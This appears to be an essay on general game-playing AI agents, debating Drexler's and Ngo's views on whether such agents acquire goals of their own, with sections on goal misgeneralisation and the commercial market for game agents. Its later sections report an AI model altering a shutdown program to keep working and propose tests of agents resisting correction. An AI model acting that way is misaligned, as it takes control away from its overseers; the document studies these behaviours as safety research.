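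The general ability lies in the model that wrote these programs. Researchers had to adapt AlphaZero to each new game themselves, whereas here the coding agent did nearly all of that work, including deciding which experiments to run. An Astra session on the roguelike cost about $15 at list prices and took around an hour at most, and the resulting program can play the game any number of times without further payments for the model. Astra's single run through Portal, where the model chose every action, would have cost $571. Portal is a very different game, so the costs aren't directly comparable, but someone who needs one game played thousands of times might still prefer the program.

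This approach also avoids the delay that ruined Astra's play in League of Legends, because the model reasons before the match. The results are limited, though, because the opponents were the games' built-in programs rather than strong human players, and the StarCraft II programs used the game's data interface instead of the screen. Nobody has tested the StarCraft II programs against AlphaStar. Still, the choice between one generalist and many specialists looks less stark if a general model can produce a new specialist in an afternoon. Improving the general model would then lead to more specialists.

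### The case that general agents will absorb the specialists

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, expect general models to replace the specialised ones that control robots and navigate 3D spaces. They expect this to happen as it did with computer-use agents, general models that operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Two years ago these agents needed separate models to find the right place to click, but now one model does the whole job.

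One research team turns physical tasks into software. If a program displays a building from a walker's viewpoint and has buttons for moving and turning, an agent that can use a spreadsheet can also walk through the building. The team entered the same agent design in four competitions at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, and changed only the software for each one.

| Competition | Task | Place | What the software supplied |
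|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scan to touch, such as a drawer handle | 1st | One model that outlines clicked parts, and another tuned on the same kind of data as the competition's |
| MeViSv2 | Mark the objects in a video that fit a sentence | 2nd | A model that outlines clicked objects and follows them through the video |
| DialNav | Find a place by asking a guide | 3rd | A second model that knows the destination and gives directions |
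| VLNVerse | Follow written directions through a 3D scene | 6th | A viewer and movement controls |

Aggarwal and Welleck also compared working through the screen with sending commands through a text-based programming interface. The two approaches scored within four points of each other in all four competitions, and the screen was ahead in two. An agent that can use a mouse apparently loses little without a special connection to each program. This is encouraging for games, because most commercial games have only a screen interface.

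The placings are weaker evidence. The agent design stayed the same, but, as in Pac-Man, task-specific engineering had moved from the agent into the software around it. In three of the four competitions, that software contained other models, which did some of the most specialised work. In OpenSUN3D the agent moved around the scan, clicked on a handle and chose among outlines supplied by the software. The lowest placing came in VLNVerse, where the software was only a viewer, although even there the agent reached its destination 87% of the time, against 91% for the best entry. The comparison between screen and programming interface doesn't separate the agent's contribution from that of the other models, since both versions used the same ones. Running the agent without those models would, but Aggarwal and Welleck report no such test.

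That may still be progress. Someone can build the software once and use it with any later agent, and the agent decides when to call each tool and whether to accept the result. But it is better evidence for a generalist that uses specialists than for one that replaces them.

Aggarwal and Welleck's experiment with robot arms bears more directly on whether general models can replace specialised ones. They trained an ordinary vision-language model with nine billion parameters and π₀.₅, a model designed for robots, on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two gift-box tasks in simulation. The ordinary model, which wrote its movements as text, succeeded in 56% of attempts and π₀.₅ in 59%, so the specialised design helped very little. The experiment does not show whether a general model could do without specialised training, because both models were trained on the tasks.

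Without such practice, a strong general model's results vary widely from one robot test to another. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly and succeeded 83.5% of the time on one set of tasks and 76% on a set requiring two arms, the highest score in that comparison. On two harder benchmarks it scored 26.9% and 19.0%. Models trained on demonstrations from a particular robot can learn how that robot moves, while Astra has to work it out from general reasoning and feedback.

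Speed also remains a problem. In the four competitions, each operation finished before the next one began, so nothing happened while the agent was thinking. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the physical world keeps moving, and list faster interaction as a future stage of development. Their nine-billion-parameter model needed about 400 milliseconds per action. Lumine 2, which started from a model of the same size and trained for a long time on recorded play, takes about a third of that per step in a live game.

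Aggarwal and Welleck propose including this kind of practice in the ordinary training of general models. If that works, one model could be both generalist and specialist. SIMA 2's lower scores in mathematics and science are a reason to measure how much the practice reduces a model's other abilities before assuming that one model can fill both roles.

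## Accepting any goal and having a goal of one's own

If one general model comes to play games, operate software and steer robots, it will accept almost any goal that a user can put into words, but it will not necessarily have goals of its own. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the ability to pursue any goal tends to produce such goals. Game agents are useful for studying this question because researchers can usually identify exactly what goal an agent was given and who gave it.

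In a goal-conditioned policy, the goal is an input, just as the picture on the screen is:

aₜ ~ π_θ( · | hₜ, g)

The notation is the same as for AdA, except that the goal g, which someone outside the policy supplies, is now separate from the history hₜ. Both the history and the goal disappear when the episode ends, and the goal of the next episode can be the opposite.

A persistent goal needs more than this. The system must keep a goal G somewhere that outlasts the episode, such as a file of notes, and must choose each new task by reference to it:

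gₖ = f(G, mₖ)

where gₖ is the task for session k and mₖ is whatever the system remembers from earlier sessions. Suppose a Valheim player tells an agent to build a wall. A goal-conditioned agent builds the wall and waits. An agent with the persistent goal of keeping the village safe builds the wall, finds the next morning that food is running low, and goes hunting, although nobody has mentioned food.

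The player may have supplied the persistent goal too, so it matters how the agent responds when the player withdraws it. An agent that carries on, or works around the player, has a goal of its own in a much stronger sense than one that drops the goal as soon as the player says so, which was only following a long-running instruction.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry criticizes the use of "goal" for both the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and include self-preservation, and the narrow targets of digital systems. A persistent goal lies somewhere between the two, since an agent could look after a village for years without caring whether anyone switched it off.

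### Drexler's case for many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own ends. He expects developers to build many AI services instead, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a text or planning a route. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover any task people wanted done. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services and counts it as general intelligence, even though no single part of it is a general agent.

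He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. A service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. Broad services are large tiles, and the gaps are tasks that no service can do yet. The picture could also be a working mechanism, in which a network turns each task and each service into a list of numbers, and the system sends the task to the service whose list is most similar:

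similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

where q describes the task and k the service. Imagine lists of only three numbers, for navigation, fighting and menu use. Crafting a sword might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), a menu service (0, 0, 1) and a fighting service (0.1, 1, 0). The similarities are about 0.97 and 0.23, so the task goes to the menu service. Real lists would have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and Drexler cites a search method that finds the nearest 100 among more than ten million of them in milliseconds.

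When no fast specialist covers a task, a slower service that can learn new tasks takes over, backed up by a still slower one that does AI research and development. The coding agents that wrote StarCraft II programs for Huang and Xiao work much like this last service. They take hours the first time, and then a fast specialist handles the task.

Drexler had also considered agents like XLand's. He thought that training curious agents in simulated worlds might be essential to general intelligence, but that acquiring human-like skills would not give them human-like goals. For bounded tasks, people could still use skills that an agent acquired through open-ended learning. Effects beyond such a task's limits in time and scope add nothing to the score, so training gives the agent no reason to plan for them.

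Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, contrasts selection by evolution with selection by AI developers. Evolution selected whole organisms that survived, so every animal's abilities serve its survival. AI developers select network weights for how well they do tasks, not for whether a particular system continues to exist. Drexler remarks that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play it. He calls the usual result of this selection "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role.

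In 2019, Drexler expected efficiency to strip out abilities that a task doesn't need, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. This part of his argument has held up poorly. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting foundation models. GPT-6 Astra translates, writes software and has finished Portal, so a single system now covers a very large part of the task space. In a later essay, Drexler relies on limiting each system's role instead of its abilities. One model proposes plans, people choose among them, other models carry out the pieces with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. He now holds that smarter systems are better in every role.

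### One system that plans for anything

The strongest reply to Drexler starts from a system that can take any goal, work towards it for months, notice when its plan has failed and make a new one. Calling this system a service doesn't limit it, because the only remaining limits are those in the user's instruction. The system accepts "Book me a flight", which is finished once the flight is booked, but it also accepts "Maximise shareholder value", which has no end point.

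In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) made several of the arguments for expecting such a system. He wrote that many tasks don't divide cleanly into parts. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he didn't see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. He also argued that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so it should be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that picks up new tasks quickly. Drexler's separate services would then have no advantage.

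Even if developers build separate services, something has to combine them. Ngo called this the overseer and thought it would need a broad understanding of the world and very long training episodes in which to carry out complex plans. A goal-directed overseer could use all the other services for its own goal. He concluded that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

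Drexler answers in *The Platform* that drawing up a plan is a bounded task, even if the plan spans decades. A model produces plans, much as it would produce images, and people compare them and discard most. That seems right about drawing up plans, but a plan that spans decades will go wrong many times, and whichever system keeps repairing it has to retain the plan's purpose. Ngo is worried about such a system. Drexler would have people assisted by AI make the repairs. Whether they would keep that job depends on incentives, and Drexler wrote in 2019 that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

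The game results so far partly support both Drexler and Ngo. Drexler wrote that a trained agent learns nothing by acting, but AdA has since learned the hidden rules of new tasks by acting, with its weights fixed. Ngo had said that this kind of quick learning would fit badly with separate services. However, AdA's memory clears at the end of each episode, so its quick learning did not give it a lasting goal. Systems such as TaskFrame show that a slow planner and a fast controller can work together. This division of tasks fits Drexler's view, although it is based on a difference in speed. Ngo had doubts about dividing up the thinking itself, which none of the game systems has tried on a task that needs it.

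*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* later started from the observation that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected. This supported Drexler's view, at least when single-game agents held all the records.

### Five cases

The two views are easier to compare if we ask, for each real system, where its goal comes from, when the goal ends, and what happens if someone takes it away.

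| Case | Where the goal comes from | When it ends | If somebody withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent with an impossible goal | The task generator or a researcher | After 900 steps, whatever happens | The agent turns to the new goal |
| SIMA 2 after finishing a task | The user | When SIMA 2 judges the task done, or time runs out | The next instruction replaces it |
| SIMA 2 directed by Gemini Pro | The user, then Gemini Pro for each step | When Gemini Pro stops sending instructions | It depends on how Gemini Pro reads the user's message |
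| Task setter choosing what to practise | The researchers' prompt, then the setter | When the researchers stop the run | The setter follows the new prompt, and the agent keeps its new skills |
| Agent told only to finish the game | The user, then the game's missions | When the story ends | Nobody has reported a test |

The XLand agent accepts a vast range of goals but keeps none of them. Some tasks asked it to make another player hold an object when that player had no reason to cooperate. A person would soon say that this couldn't be done, but the agent has no way to say so or to give up, so it must keep acting until the two-minute episode ends. This persistence isn't evidence of determination, because the next episode starts with a different goal and an empty memory, and the agent never returns to the task it failed. It also switched readily when Stooke and colleagues changed its goal partway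 through an episode.

SIMA 2 stands still after finishing a task because Bolton and colleagues put examples of standing still into its training data. They also gave extra rewards on some practice tasks to make the agent better at following instructions and easier to control. This supports Drexler's claim that developers select for what users want. But in the tests with several instructions in a row, each new instruction arrived only after the agent had completed the previous one. The tests therefore show that SIMA 2 can finish one task and take on another, but not what it does when a user cancels a task partway through.

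If an instruction is withdrawn and not replaced, a game agent will still do something unless its developers have trained it to be idle, because it runs continuously and outputs an action at every step. Boudry's claim that AI systems will sit there impassively if nobody asks them anything is true of chatbots, which don't run between messages, but not of game agents in general. The version of SIMA trained without language still gathered resources, and TaskFrame's controller sometimes killed its target even with an empty goal. Both agents learned these habits from human players, and neither is likely to defend them.

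**Direction by Gemini Pro.** When Gemini Pro directs SIMA 2, the overall goal of building a campfire is kept only in Gemini Pro's summary for itself. An engineer could read, edit or delete those few lines of English, which is close to what Drexler recommends. Gemini Pro is also an overseer in Ngo's sense, although it is a general model that the researchers connected to SIMA 2, not one they trained over long episodes to achieve its goals.

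The demonstration in which the user told the agent to do the opposite of everything from then on shows how withdrawing an instruction can go wrong even with an obedient system. If the user later says "stop doing the opposite", an agent that follows the rule literally should keep doing the opposite. The user would have to get Gemini Pro to treat the new message as a comment on the rule, not as an instruction the rule applies to. This problem doesn't require the agent to have any drive of its own, because the early instruction changes the meaning of every later one, including the one meant to cancel it.

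The task setter comes closest to picking its own goals. It can follow the agent's progress during an episode and choose tasks the agent is likely to learn from. But it works from a prompt that people wrote, and SIMA 2 receives each task as an ordinary instruction.

The three models together are harder to classify. Once the researchers start the loop, it keeps finding new tasks and getting better at ASKA without anybody asking again, which fits the definition of a persistent goal. Each model is bounded, and the persistence comes from connecting them. Drexler warned in a 2019 report that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he called for more study of when that happens. Here the researchers did intend it, and they can end it by stopping the program. None of the three models controls whether the loop runs.

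An agent told to "finish the game" adopts some smaller goals that the game does not set. The Gemini agents that killed Minecraft's dragon had to keep their characters alive, because a dead character cannot fight. Safety researchers expect almost any long-term goal to produce such subgoals, and staying alive is the one that worries them most. Drexler replies that this applies only to systems that really act on long-term goals, not to every intelligent system. An agent told to finish a game does act on one, for a day or so, but it protects its character. Nothing in the game represents the program that controls the character, so keeping the character alive is not evidence that the agent would try to keep itself running.

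### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The agents described so far pursued the goals they were given. An agent can also pursue a different goal, and in 2022 two groups of researchers published clear examples of what they called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

A team led by Lauro Langosco trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs from left to right past hazards to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent dodged the hazards as well as before but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had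 no use for.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a partner that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed just as closely, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

The reward in these games was correct, unlike cases where the scoring itself is wrong, such as a video judge that passes a campfire hidden by smoke. But training could not separate the two goals. If all 1,000 training levels have the coin at the end, "get the coin" and "run to the end" both score 1,000. If the coin is somewhere else in 20 of those levels, running to the end scores only about 980, so the reward favours getting the coin. Langosco's team found that moving the coin in a small share of the levels made the mistake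 much rarer.

Giving the agent its goal as an input helps for the same reason. An XLand agent can't rely on always running to one place, because that will fail when the goal changes. However, this only protects against habits tied to things that vary in training. When AdA headed for the black cube instead of the yellow one, it had been given the correct goal, but a habit from training overrode it.

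A drop in score is not enough to show this kind of failure. When Blüml and colleagues made Atari games easier and the agents did worse, the agents may have lost their skill. The CoinRun agent still dodged everything, so the researchers could tell its skill was intact. Giving an agent the wrong goal on purpose, as Wang and colleagues did with TaskFrame, is a good way to separate this failure from lost skill. Their controller then seldom killed the original target, so it was mostly acting on the goal it received.

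Goal misgeneralisation matters to the argument between Drexler and Ngo because it gives a goal-conditioned agent something like a goal that its user did not supply. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the end is in its weights, returns in every episode and remains when the instruction changes. In those respects it resembles a goal of the agent's own, but the agent doesn't plan for it between episodes or arrange its other activities around it. Drexler calls such cases contingent agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that comes from particular training choices or from imitating people, and that better training can correct. Ngo's side can answer that developers must notice a wrong goal before they can correct it, and that a capable agent could pursue one for a long time in situations where the right goal would lead to the same behaviour.

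Newer evidence about withdrawing goals comes from language models outside games. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered the shutdown program so that it could continue, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then stated in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and in their runs the sabotage stopped. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later reported that clearer wording reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model.

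The model need not have had a persistent goal to resist shutdown. Extensive training in finishing tasks may have led it to treat the shutdown as one more obstacle. But to the person trying to switch it off, the model behaved as though finishing the task mattered more than the instruction to stop.

### What would settle it

Drexler's view would gain support if teams of models in bounded roles did as well as single models on projects lasting weeks, including projects where the plan has to change repeatedly. It would also gain support if agents abandoned a goal after twenty hours as readily as the XLand agent does within two minutes. Ngo's view would gain support if single models did better because the models in a team couldn't share an understanding of the project. The most direct evidence for Ngo's view would be an agent that accepts a new instruction and later drifts back to the old goal,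 or that takes steps early in a task to make itself harder to redirect.

Researchers could test for the drift in a game now. Ten hours into Cyberpunk 2077, they could tell Lumine 2 to forget the story and spend the rest of the day earning money. If it was back on the main missions an hour later, they would need to compare it with a copy that was never told to follow the story, because the game keeps the next mission on the screen and the model's training recordings probably show many people following it.

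Other questions cannot be tested in any ordinary game, because nothing the agent does in the game affects whether it runs again tomorrow. High scores show that an agent is good at achieving the goal it was given. A long record of obedience does not show whether an agent has no goals of its own or has goals that have not yet conflicted with its instructions.

Researchers could build the conflict into an XLand task by giving one player a switch that replaces the other's goal. They could then see whether agents that earn reward only for their original goal learn to keep that player away from the switch. If they did, it would show that ordinary training on bounded tasks can teach an agent to resist correction. If they did not, a general model that works for weeks might still behave differently, because the result would cover only two-minute episodes and agents that cannot make plans in words.

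## Whether research and commercial pressure favours general game agents

How an agent treats its goals depends partly on what its developers set out to build, and that depends on what they hope to learn and who is paying. Many people expect both pressures to push game AI in one direction. Their argument has three premises:

1. Laboratories gain more from a general agent than from another champion at one game.
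2. Somebody will pay for generality.
3. What they pay for has to accept open-ended goals.

If all three are true, game AI should move towards general agents that take arbitrary goals.

The third premise is ambiguous, because "open-ended" can describe the range of goals an agent accepts or a single goal that never ends, such as keeping a village safe. A customer could easily want an agent that takes any request but not want one whose work never ends.

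### What laboratories want from games

A laboratory gains less from a second program that beats the best human players than from the first. AlphaGo's win in 2016 changed many researchers' minds about what learning systems could do, but a program that beat the best players of another board game today would surprise hardly anyone. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA in March 2024, it said it was shifting its focus from individual games to a general agent that takes instructions, and that high scores were not the aim.

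*SIMA 2*, by Bolton and colleagues, starts from a weakness of models like Gemini, which learn from a fixed store of text, images and video and never act on anything. Such a model can summarise a law but can't clear a dinner table. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, that chess and legal prose have proved easier for machines than the movement and perception that people manage without thinking. An agent can practise acting in a game cheaply and without breaking anything. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *SIMA 2*, presents the agent as a step towards artificial general intelligence, with important implications for robotics. A household robot has to work in houses it has never seen, and mastering a single game would do little to prepare it for that.

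David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a broader reason in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Bolton and colleagues cite. They argue that a model trained on human writing learns what people already know, and that developers have used up most of the good writing. Human writing also doesn't contain the theorems that nobody has proved yet. To get further, an agent has to produce its own data by acting and observing the results, and this data improves as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof-checking program. They also want agents to learn over months or years in pursuit of long-term goals, instead of handling one request at a time.

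*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from a definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things that the observer can't predict, and if seeing more of them makes the later ones easier to predict. Television static isn't open-ended because nobody gets better at predicting it, nor is a ticking clock, which soon becomes entirely predictable. A superhuman system would have to make discoveries that people don't expect and can learn from, so it would have to be open-ended. A model trained once on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended, at least for an observer who has studied it long enough, because there is only so much in the data to learn.

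Both arguments are about learning by acting, which does not require a video game. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a theorem prover. A laboratory can train a coding agent in much the same way, by having it run programs and see which ones work, and coding agents already have many customers. AlphaProof also uses the learning method that DeepMind developed for AlphaZero, so research on single-game agents has been useful outside games too.

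Games have an advantage for training physical skills, since an agent can't learn to walk round a table from a proof checker. The first premise, applied to game agents in particular, therefore depends largely on robotics.

### Whether skill in games reaches robots

Bolton and colleagues report results from games and generated worlds and leave robots for later. According to NYU Tandon, Julian Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded. Lumine 2 has since improved that record. Togelius's remark that the real world is both harder and easier than games applies to robots. A robot can't open a door by pressing a key, but its body stays the same, while each new game changes what the player's character can do.

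Luo and colleagues describe an experiment on how far game skills transfer, using 120 training set-ups that varied the amount of gameplay data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. Greater variety helped the models in worlds related to the ones they had trained on, but not much in distant ones. Skill with the keyboard and mouse interface carried over most widely. These results are discouraging for training robots mostly in games such as Valheim, because a robot arm has a different interface and works in a world distant from those games.

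Robot developers also have other sources of experience. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a seven-billion-parameter model that learned from a large collection of video, images and audio before learning to predict actions. It set a record success rate on a leaderboard of robot tasks, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. The company offers the model "for your robot, simulator, or game", so games are another place to apply general skills learned elsewhere.

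A laboratory could gain from general game agents even if no skills transferred, because methods can transfer. SIMA 2's practice loop, in which one model sets tasks and another judges the attempts, might work for a robot in a simulated kitchen that had never played a game. The first premise could therefore still hold, but games would then be a convenient testing ground that researchers could leave for a better one.

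### Investors are paying for generality

Game recordings are unusually good material for training a model to act because they can include every key press and mouse movement. Most ordinary video shows what happened but not the actions that caused it.

General Intuition, a New York company, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars on this idea. Its sister company, Medal, lets players upload clips of their games, and i-SCOOP reports that General Intuition trains its models on clips labelled with the exact inputs behind each move. Dina (2026), in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*, reported that the company had rejected a $500 million bid from OpenAI for its gaming video data. According to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, the company then had 25 employees and had closed the $320 million round in January 2026.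 Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, reported the next round in September, which brought the total raised to more than $650 million and nearly tripled the valuation in about eight months.

It is harder to establish what General Intuition's models can do than what its investors did, because most of the public evidence about the models comes from the company's chief executive, Pim de Witte. He says that the models can act in real time in environments they have never seen, and that the leading robotics models train on less than 1% of the action data available to General Intuition. He also told GamesBeat that moving the models to real robots had gone much faster than expected, but he gave no success rates.

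De Witte also claims that on any given day more accidents happen in driving games than across the whole United States. This is probably true, but it matters less than it seems, because people drive differently when they can crash and restart without consequences. The number of crashes therefore doesn't show how well a model trained on them would handle a real one. Medal's clips are also mostly highlights. When GamesBeat asked whether this skews the data towards victories, de Witte dismissed the concern as shallow and said the company also has access to other kinds of data. A collection of highlights would probably still teach a model more about quick reactions than about what to do over long, uneventful periods.

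General Intuition has also moved away from games. In October 2025, GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $133.7M in record deal* described it as building a "frontier research lab" dedicated to the gaming industry. By September 2026 its gameplay clips were helping to train commercial systems for robotics and autonomous driving, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026), and the company had said it had no interest in building games or game engines. Its first partners did come from games, as well as simulation and robotics, and it has opened a waiting list for others. But nobody has published what these partners pay, so the $6.2 billion valuation reflects what investors expect customers to want.

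The second premise therefore seems right that research and commercial pressure favours general agents, but it is doubtful that this pressure favours agents made for playing games. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into developing agents that can act in general, using games as the source of data.

Studios likewise supplied games to Google DeepMind and did not buy an agent from it. Bolton and colleagues say that they used commercial games licensed specifically for training and testing SIMA 2, and the announcement thanks ten companies, including Hello Games and Coffee Stain, without giving the terms. SIMA 2 is not on sale. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's website still listed it among its research projects, and as of early December the company had not publicly announced any access beyond the limited preview.

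Anyone who tries to sell a general game player will have to compete with free ones. Zou reports that Lumine 2's developers have released the model's weights, the software that runs it, the gameplay data and the training recipe.

### What studios buy for testing

Studios do have one job that calls for an agent with flexible goals. Before releasing a game, they have to check that players can finish it. A key might appear behind an impassable wall, or a character the player needs might disappear during another quest. Checking takes hours of play, and testers have to repeat it whenever the developers change the game.

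A tester has to pursue many different goals, because an agent that only tries to win may follow the same safe route every time and never find out what happens to a player who sells the magic ring or attacks the shopkeeper.

In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe Buddy, a testing agent they built at Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends. Buddy is a general-purpose language model in an ordinary harness for coding agents, with no extra training. It acts through commands such as "talk to this character" or "go to this place". It mostly reads the game's internal data, but can take a screenshot when it gets stuck.

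Buddy was tested in Dogwood, an unpublished fantasy role-playing game, so that no model could have read a walkthrough. Told only to "win the game", Buddy completed all the required quests in 12 of 13 attempts, using five models. A run cost a median of $0.69 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $13.60 with GPT-6 Astra. However, the player's character was invincible in these runs and won every fight instantly, so the runs tested exploration, conversation and planning but not combat.

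To measure bug-finding, Maniar and Banatt made 48 quests in two versions, one clean and one with a planted fault. The faults included missing objects, wrong directions and quests that broke each other. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 planted faults. Astra also found 11 real faults that nobody had planted. Another language model, with access to the game's code, checked the reports and judged none of Astra's to be false.

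Buddy keeps its goal on record between turns, and if the model stops before reaching the goal, the software prompts it to continue or to declare that it has finished. Users can also describe a style of play. Buddy confronted the Goblin King when told to win through heroic conquest, and ended the game through diplomacy when told to avoid unnecessary conflict.

This is good evidence for the third premise, as long as "open-ended" refers to the range of goals. In the bug-finding trials, each test ended when the game recorded the quests as complete, when Buddy reported a fault that blocked its progress, or when time ran out. A tester that kept playing for its own reasons would only increase the cost of testing.

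After Buddy finishes a quest, a coding agent turns the successful run into a script that repeats it without a language model. One script completed the whole game in 7.6 minutes. If a studio has 1,000 quests and Buddy tests each for 69 cents, testing them all every night would cost about $250,000 a year. Testing them once would cost $690, plus the cost of writing the scripts and repairing them when the game changes. The studio would therefore pay for the general model only occasionally and run the narrow scripts every night.

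Studios already combined broad and narrow tools before they had models like these. Luo and colleagues report that Electronic Arts used reinforcement learning in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space to test routes that are hard to navigate, and kept scripts for other behaviour. TITAN, a testing tool that uses a language model, completed 95 of 100 runs in two commercial online role-playing games and found four previously unknown bugs. Its developers say that eight testing teams have added it to their pipelines.

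So there is a market, but Riot's researchers used a general-purpose model plus software written for one game. They do see a place for an agent trained on gameplay, such as Lumine, in testing combat that depends on quick reactions.

### What players want from a companion

PUBG: Battlegrounds is a shooting game in which the last survivors win. In June 2026 its publisher, KRAFTON, ran a two-week public test that let players team up with Ally, an AI character it developed with NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that the game checks continually, handles Ally's movement, aiming and immediate combat reactions. A language model with two billion parameters interprets the situation and talks to the player. KRAFTON says that Ally understands the game's slang, maps and items, and that it runs entirely on the player's own machine.

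Ally takes spoken requests in ordinary language and has a broad range of goals, but it is a single-game agent.

Building it took a lot of PUBG-specific work. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that KRAFTON rented entire internet cafes and recruited more than 1,000 players, who played about 40,000 matches with development versions. The company first scored each version with a formula that combined measures of its speech and its actions. Testers ranked the versions quite differently from the formula, so the developers kept adjusting its weights to match what players valued.

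KRAFTON also assured players that Ally does not learn or evolve by itself in real time. The company presents this as a safety feature, although researchers spent years giving agents the ability to learn during play.

Players seem to have liked Ally. Luo and colleagues report that among survey respondents who were verified to have played with it, answers in favour of recommending it exceeded answers against by 25 percentage points. No controlled study has shown that Ally keeps people playing longer.

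Players also do not want a companion to be too competent. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 people played a virtual-reality puzzle game with four levels of help, from none to an agent that played by itself. Letting the agent play took the least effort, but it also made the game less challenging, immersive and enjoyable. A companion that could finish the game on request would therefore remove much of the challenge and enjoyment that players pay for.

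The commercial case for a general companion is that it could lower development costs. Google DeepMind calls SIMA 2 an "interactive gaming companion", and a companion that already worked in every game would save each studio from renting internet cafes. The closest thing on sale is a character that can hold a general conversation. In Fortnite, players could recruit Darth Vader to their squad and talk to him. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his words, but Epic Games' description doesn't show it controlling his tactics.

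### What makes a good opponent

Opponents are the most established use of AI in games, and they too need to do more than win. Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent, had to learn racing etiquette as well as speed, because players don't enjoy being rammed off the track.

Sony has since worked on agents whose manner the user can change. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained them for Gran Turismo 7 and Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game with robotic animals. The reward at each moment has a fixed part for the task and a variable part for style:

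r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

Each of r₁, r₂ and so on measures one style, such as saving fuel, and each θ is a weight the user can change while the game runs. The agent receives the weights as part of its input, and training covers many values.

Suppose a driver can take a corner hard, for a task reward of 10 and a tyre-wear score of −4, or gently, for 9 and −1. These numbers are invented, but they show what the weight does:

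| Weight on tyre wear | Taking the corner hard | Taking it gently | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | Hard |
| 0.5 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 | Gently |
| −0.5 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 | Hard, by a wide margin |

In the real game, a negative weight made the agent drift, deliberately sliding through corners. In Horizon Forbidden West, the agent learned 18 styles, such as favouring a particular weapon, and used them against 19 kinds of machine. Training it on so many styles was practical partly because changing the style changes only the reward, not what happens in the game, so the researchers could rescore each recorded moment under four other style settings.

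Capobianco and colleagues distinguish this from goal-conditioned learning. A cleaning robot that works quietly because the baby is asleep is still doing the same task, but in a different way, much as an adverb modifies a verb. Their agents can't take up a different task or adopt a style that nobody has written a reward for. Even so, such agents may be what most studios want from an opponent, since a racing game needs rivals who drive cautiously or aggressively, not rivals who can do unrelated tasks such as building a campfire.

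Players notice odd behaviour as well as weakness. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) collected comments from people who had faced opponents that used a language model for planning and reinforcement learning for control. One player found them "too bad to be human" but tactical, and another found them more of a challenge because they won some rounds. The opponents' pointless jumping showed that they were not human.

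Fairness is the best commercial argument for agents that play from the screen. De Witte complains that ordinary bots read the game's internal data and so know where a player is hiding, which forces developers to weaken them in other ways. An agent that plays from the screen sees only what a player sees. The same interface lets one agent play many games, so a studio that wants fair opponents might end up choosing a general agent even though it needs it for only one game.

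### Speed, cost and cheating

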